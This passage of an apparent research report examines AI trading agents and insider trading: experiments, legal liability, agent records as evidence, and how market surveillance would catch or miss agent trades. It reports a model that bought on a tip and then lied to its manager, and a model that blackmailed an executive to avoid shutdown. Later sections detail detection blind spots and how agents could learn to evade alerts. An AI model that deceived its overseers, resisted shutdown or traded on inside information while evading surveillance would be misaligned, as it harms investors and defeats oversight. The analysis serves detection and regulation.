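| Ruthless | 77% | 44% | 96% | 55% |

Onyame and colleagues highlight the result for teams instructed to act lawfully, where honesty training worked by far the best. Averaged over all four sets of instructions, trained teams still bought in nearly 45% of runs under this pressure. Honesty training therefore seems to help most when the owner also tells the agent to obey the law, which an owner who wants to profit from inside information has no reason to do.

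### Why a staged tip gives no real-world rate

The 35.4% figure is the chance that an agent buys once it has a tip. How often agents commit insider trading also depends on how often they get one:

Share of decisions that involve insider trading = chance of receiving a tip × chance of buying on it

Nobody has measured how often trading agents receive inside information. If an agent received it before one decision in 100 and had a 35.4% chance of buying each time, about one decision in 280 would be insider trading. If it received inside information before one decision in 10,000, the rate would be about one in 28,000.

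The chance of buying is an average over conditions that the researchers chose. A quarter of the runs used the ruthless instructions, but there is no reason to think that a quarter of real owners would write similar ones. Under the threat of deletion, changing only the instructions moved the single agents' rate from 10% to 77%, so a different mix of instructions would have given a very different average.

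These tests could overstate how often real agents would behave badly, because researchers design them to provoke bad behavior, as Manabat points out, and few real agents work under threat of deletion. They could also understate it, because the simulated tip was unmistakably secret. A real tip might be a vague line in a long document, and an agent that would refuse an obvious tip might use that line without any sign of recognizing what it was. The seven models were also old by late 2026, since their developers had released them all by early 2025. Newer models may behave better or worse.

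### How inside information could reach an agent

An agent can receive inside information without anyone meaning to supply it, most simply through a shared folder or inbox. Suppose a customer connects one agent to a work email account and a brokerage account so that it can summarize messages and manage savings. If a colleague emails the customer about an unannounced takeover, the agent can trade on it.

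Manabat describes an experiment by the AI developer Anthropic that shows how an agent can use private messages in ways nobody intended. A model with access to a fictional company's email learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he canceled the shutdown. The experiment didn't involve trading, and Anthropic designed it so that blackmail seemed to be the only way to avoid the shutdown.

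Search tools create a similar risk inside financial firms. Banks use ethical walls, which are rules about who may see what, to keep deal teams' information from traders. If both groups use the same AI system, a trader's agent could search for news about a company and retrieve a deal team's memo. Manabat suggests separate licenses for different teams and regular audits to check that the system follows these rules.

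Employees also paste secrets into AI tools their employers haven't approved. Manabat cites a survey by the security firm CybSafe and the National Cybersecurity Alliance in which 38% of employees said they shared sensitive work information with AI tools. This is weaker evidence of a route to trading agents, because the information would still have to get from the tool's provider to such an agent.

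Another agent can pass on the information, as in the simulated teams, or only a conclusion drawn from it. Ren and colleagues give an invented example involving false news. On day 1, an agent reads an altered headline about the chip company Nvidia and stores the belief that the company's outlook is positive. It buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and orders another 1,000 on day 5. If the headline had been a merger tip, the stored belief would look the same, and an agent that received only the belief could not tell that it came from inside information. Some existing designs share beliefs between agents this way.

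### Who should answer for the trade

Suppose an investment firm's agent reads a client's merger plans and buys the target's shares, and nobody at the firm notices. The duty of confidentiality is easy to establish, because the firm owes it to the client. But the trader must also have been aware of the inside information, and the Supreme Court has read the fraud rule to require an intent to deceive. Intent is much harder to establish, because no employee who could be charged had read the plans.

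The case would be straightforward if a manager had told the agent to use the plans. If the manager knew only that the agent could read deal files and let it trade anyway, the SEC could argue recklessness, which most US appeals courts accept in place of intent. If the manager had no reason to expect the agent to see such files, a fraud charge would probably fail. European law may be easier to apply, because its test of whether someone "ought to know" that information is inside information doesn't require proof of an intent to deceive.

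The SEC's rule on awareness also gives firms a defense if the individual who made the investment decision was unaware of the inside information and the firm had reasonable policies to prevent insider trading. When an autonomous agent trades, no individual makes the decision. A firm could argue that nobody was aware of the inside information, and the SEC could reply that the defense assumes a human decision-maker.

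There is no agreement on who should be responsible for an agent's trades. Robinhood's terms put all the risk of an agent's orders on the customer and state that Robinhood does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. There is some logic to this, since the customer chooses the agent, instructs it and keeps the profit. According to Ren and colleagues, the European Securities and Markets Authority similarly holds investment firms fully responsible for algorithms they get from other companies.

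Foster and Sherman are less willing to excuse brokers and developers. They object that AI developers have worked largely outside securities regulation while their systems make or enable investment decisions, and they ask whether a broker keeps all its usual obligations when a customer brings their own agent. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) argues that terms like Robinhood's don't settle such questions. If an agent's trading counts as investment advice, the legally responsible adviser could be the developer, the platform or the firm that licenses the tool. The SEC may end up deciding who is responsible case by case, over years of litigation.

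Manabat places responsibility on financial firms because fines and prison can deter people but not software. The note recommends that a person approve every action an agent selects. This would prevent some insider trades, but the agent would no longer be autonomous, and an approver who saw only the order might not know about the tip.

FINRA's rules already require brokers to supervise their own trading. A case over poor supervision would depend on whether the firm's controls were reasonable, so the SEC or FINRA wouldn't have to prove what anyone knew. If a firm's agent acted without instructions, this looks more workable than a fraud case. It would not apply to retail customers, who have no such duty.

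### What an agent's records could prove

Market data can show that an agent bought before the news, but not what it had read. The agent's own records could show that, and in more detail than investigators usually get about a person, because software can log every document it opens. Jami, by contrast, learned about the Semrush takeover in a conversation that left no record.

Ren and colleagues list ten kinds of record that a reviewer might need. Applied to a suspected insider trade, six of them could establish the following:

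| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| Time-stamped inputs | Whether the agent had the tip before it placed the order, and where the tip came from |
| Memory | When the agent stored a conclusion from the tip, and which later orders relied on it |
| Messages between agents | Which agent passed the tip on |
| Model version and instructions | Whether the owner told the agent to obey the law or to ignore it |
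| Human approvals | Who released the order |
| Replay | Whether the agent would have bought without the tip |

Investigators can replay an AI agent's decision, which they can't do with a human trader's. They could run the same decision 100 times with the merger memo and 100 times without it. If the agent bought 90 times with the memo and 5 times without it, the memo almost certainly influenced the original purchase.

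Rerunning the agent once would prove little. In one set of tests that Ren and colleagues describe, the most advanced models repeated their decisions on identical inputs only 50% to 96% of the time. Developers also update the models they offer online, so the version that made the trade may no longer be available.

### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

The simulations show that an investigator may learn little by asking an agent why it bought. In Onyame and colleagues' experiment, a Llama model that had bought on the tip wrote in its private reasoning that it needed to avoid revealing this. It then told the manager that its algorithms had found strong potential in the stock and that the timing was fortunate.

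The model's private reasoning exposed it in that case, so investigators should read such reasoning when they can get it. But an agent may have used a tip even if its reasoning doesn't mention one. Ren and colleagues cite a test in Alpha Arena in which a model's visible reasoning differed from its internal reasoning, and a study of financial classification in which models' explanations of which inputs mattered didn't match the inputs that drove their answers. Some developers also reward models for profitable trades during training, which shapes both their written reasoning and their trades.

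Ren and colleagues therefore rank an agent's explanation as the weakest kind of evidence, below logs of its orders, tool calls and memory. Records from exchanges and brokers rank highest because the agent can't change them. In the Nvidia example, the agent's own book shows 3,000 shares, but the broker's statement shows 2,800. The ranking is of limited help with insider trading, because a broker's record is excellent evidence of what the agent bought, but only the less reliable internal logs can show that it had read the tip.

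Those logs may be incomplete. Ren and colleagues looked for studies that recorded five things about each decision: the time-stamped inputs, the reasoning, the link between the order and its purpose, the model version, and any human intervention. The most any study recorded was three. Their classification is provisional. It covers research systems, so commercial firms may keep better records.

The actions of a team of agents are harder to reconstruct than those of a single agent. In a test on failed multi-agent runs outside finance, the best method identified the agent responsible for the failure 53.5% of the time and the step that caused it only 14.2% of the time.

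Better permission checks don't solve the problem either. Ren and colleagues describe one design in which the agent can only propose a trade, and separate software checks the proposal against the agent's permissions before releasing the order. In a test, this design blocked all 36 unauthorized actions, while an agent with the rules in its instructions accepted 20 of them. But a purchase of a permitted stock within the agent's limits would pass those checks even if a tip had prompted it.

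It is also unclear whether anyone has to keep the necessary logs. US brokers must store their electronic records so that nobody can alter them without leaving a trace, but the rule doesn't settle whether an agent's instructions, retrieved documents and memory count as records. The European Union's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, but its list of these doesn't include algorithmic trading. In April 2026, US regulators replaced their guidance to banks on managing model risk, and the new guidance excludes AI agents.

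Brokers may not have access to the most important log of a retail agent's activity. Robinhood's support staff can review what a customer asked an agent to do and what the agent did. But if the tip arrived through the customer's email, the email service, the AI provider or the customer would probably hold the record of it, and investigators would have to know to ask for it.

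## How well each measure would catch an AI agent

No published experiment seems to have tested insider-trading measures on AI agents that hold inside information. Onyame and colleagues' merger-tip experiment included no such measures, and Luo and colleagues' surveillance test covered only market manipulation. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) studied whether prices in 1,772 experimental prediction markets came to reflect the private information of the AI agents trading in them. An early simulation, *Fraudulent agents in an artificial financial market*, put one insider among traders who bought and sold at random and found that the insider earned significantly more.

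Related evidence is also missing. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) found no study of how far a compromised agent moves a market where other LLM agents trade. Ren and colleagues found no study that records coordination between agents at different firms in a live market. Estimates of how the measures would perform therefore rely on inference from human cases, economic models and arithmetic.

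### One agent buying for 20 days

Suppose an LLM agent learns that a company will receive a takeover bid. It buys $7,500 of the shares on each of the 20 trading days before the announcement, or $150,000 in all. Investors trade $20 million of the stock a day, so its purchases make up about 0.04% of volume. The bid raises the price by 40%, and the agent makes about $60,000.

An event study of returns would almost certainly miss this. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, charged simulated agents for moving the price with a square-root rule:

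Price impact = daily volatility × √(order / average daily volume)

For a share with a daily volatility of 2%, a $7,500 order moves the price by 0.04%. At the median values in Ahern's sample of human trades, a $10,000 order moved the price by a similar amount, about 0.03%. The agent therefore adds less than 0.1% to the price over the last two days, but a share this volatile has to rise 3.6% in that time to exceed the old UK threshold. Its buying raises the chance of a flag from 10% to about 10.5%.

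Abnormal volume is no better at catching the agent. The FCA compares volume in the last 10 days before an announcement with volume in a benchmark period, the 20 days before those. If the standard deviation of daily volume is 30% of its average, volume has to rise by about a quarter, or $5 million a day, to be significant. The agent adds $7,500 a day, and half of its buying falls in the benchmark period.

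PIN, which is based on order counts, would hardly change. In a stock with 500 buys and 500 sells on an ordinary day, one purchase a day by the agent would raise the number of buys to 501, and random variation of about 22 buys is normal under the model. Order imbalance would change by at most 0.04 percentage points, compared with an average of 11% in Ahern's data. On days when other people are mostly selling, the agent's purchases would slightly reduce the absolute imbalance.

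Only account-level tests could detect the agent's trading. They compare an account's trading with its own past, so it doesn't matter how small the agent is compared with the market. The agent bought on 20 days and never sold, and its profit was about six times the $10,006 in the Icosavax case. If the account had not traded the stock before, its trading would meet all three of the FCA's criteria: an unusual security, one-sided trading and a significant profit.

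Another approach also compares the account with similar ones. *Dimensionality reduction techniques to support insider trading detection* (2024), written partly by staff of Consob, Italy's market regulator, looks for sudden breaks in an investor's activity before price-sensitive news. It describes a method that groups investors by features such as turnover and maximum exposure, so that someone who seldom trades isn't compared with a busy fund.

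### Changing one condition at a time

If the tip expires tomorrow, the agent has to spend the whole $150,000 in one day, and its purchases make up 0.75% of that day's volume. They move the price by about 0.2% and change order imbalance by about 0.7 percentage points. These effects are larger than before but still far too small to notice. Order imbalance predicted hurried insider trading in Ahern's human cases, but Kacperczyk and Pagnotta's insiders made up about 10% of share volume on the days they traded, 13 times this agent's share. Urgency helps a market-level test only if the hurried trader is also large. It also helps ASIC's account test, which covers the last ten trading days and would now include all of the purchases instead of half.

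Of the four changes, buying options does the most to make a single agent visible in market-level data. At the roughly $66 per contract that Jami paid for his Semrush options, $150,000 buys about 2,280 contracts. If the company's options usually trade 2,000 contracts a day, an agent that spreads its purchases over 20 days accounts for about 5% of option volume, roughly 140 times its share of the stock's volume in the original example. If it buys everything in one day, it accounts for more than half of option volume. The ratio of option volume to share volume, the most robust signal in Kacperczyk and Pagnotta's cases, would then more than double.

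**An account that rarely trades.** If a customer's account made three trades last year and then bought the same stock every day for a month, the change would be obvious. A newly opened account is harder to judge, because ASIC's 60-day baseline would be incomplete until the account was about three months old. For many of Robinhood's new agent accounts, almost any purchase would be the account's first in that stock, so the "unusual security" criterion would exclude very few purchases.

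Account-level tests work worst on a fund that trades thousands of securities daily. The fund trades the stock regularly, so the purchase isn't unusual. Suppose its daily net purchases of the stock have a standard deviation of $50,000. Over 20 days, the standard deviation of the total is about $224,000, so an extra $150,000 wouldn't stand out. The fund also buys so many stocks that it will own some takeover targets by luck. Finding the illicit trade would probably require the agent's own logs.

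### A thousand agents with the same leak

Suppose a search tool exposes the deal memo to the agents of 1,000 customers, and each agent buys $7,500 of shares a day for 20 days. Together they buy $7.5 million a day, or 37.5% of the stock's usual volume. If these purchases come on top of normal trading, they make up 27% of the new total.

| | One agent, 20 days | One agent, one day | 1,000 agents, 20 days |
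|---|---|---|---|
| Share of usual daily volume | 0.04% | 0.75% | 37.5% |
| Price rise in the last two days (3.6% needed) | Under 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% to 2.4% |
| Volume compared with the FCA's benchmark (about +25% needed) | +0.02% | +0.08% | +16% |
| Order imbalance, if other trading is balanced | 0.04% | 0.7% | 27% |

The volume result is surprisingly weak because the agents' early purchases fall in the second half of the benchmark and raise its average to $23.75 million a day. The final ten days average $27.5 million, only 16% more. Against a benchmark from before the leak, the rise would be 37.5%, which would usually be significant. For the same reason, a leak that started ten days before the news would be easier to detect than one that started 20 days before.

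The price estimate is rough. The lower figure treats the 20 days of buying as one large order, and the higher one treats each day separately. Wang also capped orders at 1% of a stock's average daily volume, far below the order sizes in this case. Even the higher figure is below the 3.6% threshold, although ordinary price movements would lift the total above it about a third of the time.

The agents' trading would show clearly in both the order imbalance and the order counts if they accepted the prices on offer instead of waiting for sellers. If each agent placed one order a day, there would be 1,500 buys and 500 sells a day, and the PIN model would give a probability of almost 1 that those days had private news. The stock's annual PIN would still be only about 7%, because the other 232 trading days would be normal.

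Account-level tests would have 1,000 suspicious accounts to find, with about $60 million in combined profits. The similarity between the accounts would be further evidence. Jaeger and colleagues designed their network method for company insiders, but they say it works on any time-stamped trades. Twenty trading days would just meet the method's minimum of four overlapping weeks. Investigators could then look for what the accounts had in common, such as the search tool.

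### Why innocent agents also trade together

Large groups of agents already make the same trade without any apparent leak. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,505 accounts whose agents all ran on the same model. The agents traded 12 cryptocurrency tokens with users' money for three weeks, and their portfolios became more alike over that time. On March 1, 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within one hour.

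A second group of agents saw a list of nine contracts: the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most traded. These contracts made up 46.5% of the agents' new positions, compared with 8.9% if the agents had chosen at random. The agents were 1.75 times as likely to choose the third-biggest gainer, which was on the list, as the fourth-biggest, which wasn't. Barton and colleagues conclude that the list itself caused the difference.

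Using different models may not solve the problem. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's orders that responded to the gap between the share's price and its true value, then measured how similar the remaining parts were. More capable models were more alike, and having the same developer made no significant difference. The variance of the average remaining order is:

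Variance = (1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

N is the number of agents, σ² is the variance for one agent, and ρ is the average correlation between agents. Adding agents shrinks the first term but not the second. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010. With these values, the average of 1,000 agents would have about the same variance as the average of two independent traders.

Ren and colleagues cite Federal Reserve experiments in which LLM agents herded less than people did. They also cite a separate study in which models largely copied whatever analyst rating they saw. The results may differ because the agents had different information.

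Shared reactions to public news would cause false positives. Suppose these reactions produce 100 bursts of agent buying a month, while leaks produce one. If 5% of the 100 happen to come just before good company news, a regulator would see about five false positives for each real leak.

Shuffling traders' names, as Jaeger and colleagues did, only partly removes this problem. It accounts for a burst of trading after one piece of news, but agents that run on the same model could react alike to every piece of news. They would then look coordinated even if none of them had inside information.

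A false rumor could also look like a leak. In a market simulation, Ross and colleagues showed every agent the same commentary claiming that the share's true value was 25% to 30% lower than it appeared. Many agents then traded in the wrong direction, and when only LLM agents and the market maker were left in the market, pricing errors reached five to seven times the baseline. Investigators could not distinguish this trading from insider trading by volume and order imbalance. They could do so with account-level tests once the real news came out, because the agents would have lost money.

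It would also help to check which agents traded, because a leak reaches only those with access to its source, while public news reaches nearly all of them. If 1,000 agents connected to one search tool bought a stock, and thousands of others running the same model did not, investigators would have good reason to examine the tool first.

### Would repeated profits before news stand out?

Profits from inside information should stand out more for an LLM agent than for a skilled analyst, because the agents tested so far have shown little legitimate skill. In the benchmark behind the price-impact rule, released in November 2026, Wang had six models trade 56 large US stocks in simulations of 2020, 2022 and most of 2026. None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha, the return left after accounting for exposure to the market and to broad styles such as growth stocks. The average alpha was −2.3% a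 year. The models were small to mid-sized, so larger ones might do better.

Alpha is too imprecise to reveal a single insider trade. A typical run's estimate had a standard error of 7.2% a year, so an agent's alpha would have to be about 14% a year to be statistically significant, but a $60,000 profit is only 6% of a $1 million account. A regulator would do better to look only at trades made before news.

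*The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* provides a baseline for such trades. In this second paper, Wang (2026) had agents decide whether to trade before 598 earnings announcements. The agents predicted the direction of the price reaction correctly between 47.3% and 54.5% of the time, about as well as a coin toss. For a significant result, an agent had to be right 54.2% of the time across all 598 announcements, or 62.7% of the time across the 75 that came after every model's training data ended.

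An insider should be right much more often, so a regulator should need fewer trades to detect one. The next table shows roughly how many independent trades a regulator would need for an 80% chance of distinguishing a trader's record from coin tosses. The first column of results is for a single account already under suspicion. The second is for a search of 150,000 accounts with at most a 5% chance of flagging any account by luck.

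| How often the trader is right | Trades needed, one account | Trades needed, 150,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 800 | 3,500 |
| 60% | 200 | 900 |
| 70% | 50 | 220 |
| 80% | 20 | 90 |
| 90% | 12 | 50 |

All trades on the same news event count as one here, so the 20 purchases in the original example count once because they are all bets on one takeover. The median insider in Kacperczyk and Pagnotta's published sample made only two trades. An LLM agent that reads one stray email would never produce enough events for detection, but a reinforcement-learning agent trained on a leaking data feed might.

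Whether an agent traded in the right direction is also a poor test for takeovers, because a bid nearly always raises the target's price and most LLM agents mainly buy. In Wang's earnings test, 97% of the trades by one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, were purchases. An agent that only buys will be right about nearly every target it happens to own. A better test is whether it buys targets just before bids more often than expected by chance.

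Suppose 2.5% of companies receive a bid each year and an agent makes 200 random purchases a year. Each purchase has about a 0.1% chance of falling in the ten trading days before a bid for that company. Among 150,000 such accounts, about 170 would make three or more of these well-timed purchases in a year by luck, about eight would make four or more, and probably none would make five. Five well-timed takeover purchases would therefore be stronger evidence of insider trading than dozens of correct predictions about earnings.

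This calculation assumes that the accounts choose independently. If 1,000 agents with the same model buy a target for the same innocent reason, they all get the same lucky success. A few such coincidences could make a whole group of agents look like insiders.

Goel, Hansen and Kanniainen (2024), in *Topological Clustering of Agents in Information Contagions*, tried to reduce false positives by flagging only investors who profit consistently just before a company's announcements and do much worse at other times. Their method groups investors separately on each condition, discards groups that overlap with less suspicious ones, and keeps only investors who remain under both conditions. It outperformed other methods on artificial data in which the researchers knew who was informed. The second condition should help detect LLM agents, which seem to have no edge at other times, but the method needs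 several announcements per investor.

A regulator should also be careful about which honest agents it uses for comparison. According to Wang, GPT-5.6 Luna, given only a stock's ticker and the dates, correctly predicted 59.2% of earnings reactions from before its training data ended and 53.3% of later ones. The first figure probably includes some outcomes the model had memorized. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that none fully dealt with model memory, the timing of information or trading costs. If a regulator treated the profits in such studies as normal, it might dismiss an insider's profits as ordinary skill.

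### The measures compared

The evidence in this table comes from people or artificial data, never from informed AI agents:

| Measure | Favorable conditions | Blind spots | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event-study returns | Many agents buying in the last two days | Small or early purchases; published rumors | Moderate: known insiders' trading days had price rises |
| Abnormal volume | Many agents that start buying after the benchmark period | Small purchases; volatile markets | Moderate: the most consistent measure in human cases |
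| PIN | Many extra orders on a few days | Single announcements; innocent busy days | Weak: mostly follows turnover |
| Order imbalance | Short-lived tips and a large share of volume | Patient buyers; shared reactions to news | Mixed: worked in Ahern's urgent cases but failed in the hacking study |
| Option-to-share volume | Large option purchases | Agents that buy only shares | Moderate: rose before both takeovers and earnings news |
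| Account-level tests | One-sided buying by an account with a long, quiet history | Busy funds; new accounts; lucky investors | Limited: ASIC considers its version more robust than its price test |
| Repeated profits before news | Continuing access to leaks | Single tips; many agents with the same luck | Limited: Goel and colleagues could check known cases only in artificial data |
| Coordination between accounts | One leak that reaches many agents | A lone agent; agents with the same model | Weak: few matches with past cases in Jaeger and colleagues' results |

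## Whether trading agents could learn to avoid detection, 2015 to 2026

An LLM agent that buys $7,500 of shares a day for 20 days leaves almost no trace in market-level data, even if it makes no attempt to hide. A much larger agent could also become hard to detect without trying to, because large purchases push up the price it pays and spreading them out saves money. Suppose it wants $15 million of the same stock, which trades $20 million a day. By the square-root rule, buying everything in one day moves the price by about 1.7% and costs roughly $260,000. Spreading the purchases evenly over the 20 days costs about $58,000, a saving of about $200,000, if the effect of each day's buying fades before the next.

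Reinforcement learning is already in wide use for keeping trading costs down, as Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, point out. An agent that seeks to avoid detection has a different goal, because something in its training or instructions makes flags costly to it:

Reward for minimizing costs = profit − trading costs

Reward for avoiding detection = profit − trading costs − penalty × number of flags

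The cost-minimizing agent never gives up profit to avoid detection. Its trades may be nearly invisible in prices and volumes, but its account will still show one-sided buying of a single stock before the news. An agent with the second reward would accept a lower profit to avoid flags, whichever data they came from.

### Traders that learn to hold back

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) provides the best evidence that learning agents can come to trade more quietly without any deceptive aim. It extends Kyle's model to several insiders, usually two, played by reinforcement-learning agents. A new asset trades in each period, and the agents know its value. The other participants are noise traders, a market maker who works out a pricing rule from past trades, and investors who buy when the price is below the asset's usual value, ignoring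 what other people's orders might reveal.

Each agent uses Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of the long-run profit it expects from each order size in each situation. After every trade, it updates one entry:

New estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (latest profit + ρ × best estimate for the next period)

α sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and ρ is the weight on future profit. In the main simulations α was 0.01 and ρ was 0.95. The agents began by choosing orders at random and gradually moved to the orders with the highest estimates. They couldn't communicate, and nothing in their reward referred to regulators.

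The agents ended up trading less than competing insiders should. In the earlier example of Kyle's model, the share price is $50, the true value is $60 and λ is $0.00025 per share. Two competing insiders buy more in total than a single insider would, because each ignores the fact that its own buying raises the other's price. In simulations with little noise trading, the agents' profits were about 75% of the way from competition to perfect cooperation. If λ stays fixed, that implies:

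| Two insiders | Each one's order | Total order | Expected price | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | 13,333 shares | 26,667 shares | $56.67 | $44,444 |
| 75% of the way to cooperation | 11,667 shares | 23,333 shares | $55.83 | $48,611 |
| Cooperating perfectly | 10,000 shares | 20,000 shares | $55.00 | $50,000 |

How the agents learned restraint depended on the market. When there was little noise trading and many investors ignored the information in prices, each agent could tell from the last price whether the other had traded heavily. The agents learned to respond to an unusually large price move by trading heavily for a period or two, which hurt both of them and made restraint more profitable. When Dou and colleagues removed the previous price from what the agents could observe, the extra profit disappeared.

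With heavy noise trading, or few such investors, the agents held back because of a flaw in how they learned. For example, a large order might earn $100 on average and a small one $90. If noise traders happen to buy at the same time as the agent on several occasions, the agent's estimate for the large order might fall to $85. The agent then switches to the small order and stops collecting the results that would correct the mistake. An estimate that is too high doesn't last, because the agent keeps placing the large order until the estimate drifts back to about $100. Profits vary more on large orders than on small ones, so the agent is more likely to abandon large orders by mistake.

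Itay Goldstein, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that in both cases the agents "basically converge to this pattern where they are not acting aggressively".

This would make informed trading somewhat harder to find in order flow. In the example, the agents' total order is an eighth smaller than under competition, so informed trading adds about 23% less variance to order flow. The effect is modest, and the two agents still move the price more than Kyle's single insider, who would raise it to $55. It is also unclear how Kyle's lambda would change. Dou and colleagues found that the agents' restraint made the market less liquid, but they measured liquidity by how much of an extra noise order the market maker has to absorb, not by price impact.

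A lone agent has no rival to cooperate with, so only the flaw in learning could make it hold back in this way. The simulations always included at least two informed agents.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" for behavior that, by the researchers' own account, involves no agreement, communication or intent. The distinction may matter a great deal in competition law, but it makes no difference to surveillance, because smaller orders reveal less whatever the reason for them.

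All the agents in the simulations ran the same algorithm with the same settings, which made restraint easier to sustain. Real agents may also be similar to one another. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that agents with the same underlying model or similar training data may share errors, so a habit of underreacting to information could make many agents trade less aggressively at once.

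The agents also needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on a strategy. At one period per trading day, 20 million periods would take about 79,000 years, so an agent could learn this way only in a simulator.

Learning doesn't always make agents harder to detect. In slides for a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) describes a second study, in which agents that plan ahead learned to create bubbles by buying aggressively together and then caused crash-like reversals when they sold. Tests based on prices would easily detect these swings.

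### Manipulation that nobody programmed

Learning agents have also found illegal strategies in simulations, but in early work researchers supplied the strategies. In *Learning Unfair Trading*, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) gave an agent a list of actions that included spoofing, or placing orders to mislead other traders. All the agent could learn was when spoofing was more profitable than honest trading.

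Three later studies left the agent to discover manipulation on its own: Mizuta's *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (2020), the July 2026 paper by Tsaknaki and colleagues, and Zhou, Chen and Wei's *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (July 2026).

| Study | Simulated market | Learning method | Result |
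|---|---|---|---|
| Mizuta | 900 traders who respond to value, trends and chance | Genetic algorithm, 15 million market runs | The most profitable strategy was manipulation |
| Tsaknaki and colleagues | A formula for how orders move the price | Reinforcement learning, 500 practice episodes | Profit at low and intermediate volatility, but no significant profit at high volatility |
| Zhou and colleagues | 20,000 small traders who follow recent returns | Evolutionary search over a neural network's settings | Average return of 37.7% over 2,000 simulated days |

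A genetic algorithm keeps the best of many candidate solutions, combines and randomly changes them, and repeats the process. Mizuta's candidates were lists of 800 actions, each to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. The trades in the winning list moved the price and profited from the reaction of trend-following traders.

In a comparison run, the agent's orders could not affect the price, and it learned only to buy undervalued shares. Backtests on historical prices work the same way, so developers who train an agent only on past prices are unlikely to teach it manipulation by accident. Mizuta ran the experiment only once, and the other traders behaved identically in every market run, so the winning list may have suited only that market history. The experiment shows that an agent can discover manipulation, but not how likely it is to do so.

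In Tsaknaki and colleagues' market, large orders move the price by less per share than small ones, and the agent has to finish with no shares. These conditions made manipulation profitable in theory, and the agent's average profit was statistically significant at the two lower of the three volatility levels. But both were less than a fifth of the highest level, which the researchers based on the volatility of Microsoft's shares. At that more realistic level, even a strategy calculated with full knowledge of the market earned no significant profit.

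The agent may also have learned less than the result suggests. The training formula rewarded it for each purchase, and the rules made it sell everything at the end, so it could have found a profitable pattern without learning how its orders affected the price.

Zhou and colleagues' agent repeatedly pushed the price up and sold at a profit, completing 8 to 11 cycles in each simulation. The cycles depended on the square-root rule for price impact. When the researchers made impact proportional to order size in a simplified version of the model, sustained cycles became impossible. The researchers had given the agent one manipulative tool, wash trading, in which a trader buys from itself to create a false impression of activity. This tool wasn't essential, because the trained agent earned slightly more when wash trades had no effect on the price. The agent was also very large, holding up to 14.6%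 of the tradable shares.

The three simulations show that an agent can find a prohibited strategy because it is profitable, without anyone describing the strategy to it. None of this directly establishes that an agent would learn to trade on inside information, or to conceal such trading. Manipulators profit by moving the price, but moving the price reduces an insider's profit. Mizuta's agent made price swings larger, while a learning insider would have reason to keep them small. The simulations also contained no regulator, detector or penalty, so the agents had no reason to conceal their trading.

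### What an agent would need to learn from

Simulated manipulators can adapt to detectors too. In *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), a search program found spoofing strategies that raised no alerts, but avoiding alerts made the manipulation less effective. The program could find these strategies because the simulator showed after each attempt whether it had raised an alert.

Real enforcement gives traders very little feedback about whether a trade was detected, because investigations take months and most referrals lead to no charges. A trader who hears nothing can't tell whether every test missed the trade or an analyst looked at it and decided not to pursue it.

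The feedback also takes many trades and prosecutions to collect. Patel and Putniņš put the chance of detection and prosecution at about 14% for insider trading before mergers. If a more cautious way of trading halved that to 7%, an agent would need to trade on about 300 tips with each approach to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and its owner would face about 60 prosecutions in the process.

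Alerts inside a firm arrive much faster. Nandi and colleagues also tested LLM agents on legitimate trading tasks, in which the agents made a decision every simulated minute and received the reason for any rejected order. If a firm ran 1,000 simulated trades an hour, the 600 trials from the example would take 36 minutes.

A firm might also penalize the agent during training for triggering the firm's alerts, hoping to make it comply with the law. The agent would then have the second reward formula, although nobody meant to teach it concealment. It could learn to avoid the alerts without avoiding the misconduct, and the firm would see the drop in alerts as a success.

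Even a count of zero alerts may be weak evidence of how an agent behaves. Some of the controls that Nandi and colleagues tested blocked every order that could have triggered a particular alert, so the count for that alert would have been zero however the agent behaved.

The number of trials an agent needs depends heavily on the task, from Tsaknaki and colleagues' 500 episodes to the billions of periods in some of Dou and colleagues' simulations. Only a simulator could provide trials on the larger scale, and what an agent learns there may not work in a real market. Nandi and colleagues took strategies that had raised no alerts in their simulator and replayed them on actual price movements of two Nasdaq stocks. Without controls on the orders, the strategies raised alerts in 16 to 23 of 30 trading periods, depending on the setting, because real prices moved more than simulated ones. When the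 program searched for strategies again using the real price movements, alerts fell to three or four of 30 periods, but in one setting the gain from manipulation fell by about 70%.

A simulator for insider trading would be harder to build because it would have to reproduce company news, other people's trading before the news, and the judgment of the analysts who decide which accounts look suspicious. Training on past prices would be a poor substitute because those prices don't respond to the agent's orders. Unless the developers added a penalty for price impact, the agent would have no reason to keep its orders small and could easily end up more conspicuous than a human insider.

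### An agent that has read the rules

An LLM agent could skip much of this trial and error. The FCA and ASIC publish how they calculate their statistics, SEC complaints describe trades that led to charges, and both may be in a model's training data. In the merger-tip experiment by Onyame and colleagues, single agents bought less often in response to the risk of detection, without any practice. The published results don't cover whether they also traded less visibly, so the experiment shows deterrence but not evasion of market surveillance.

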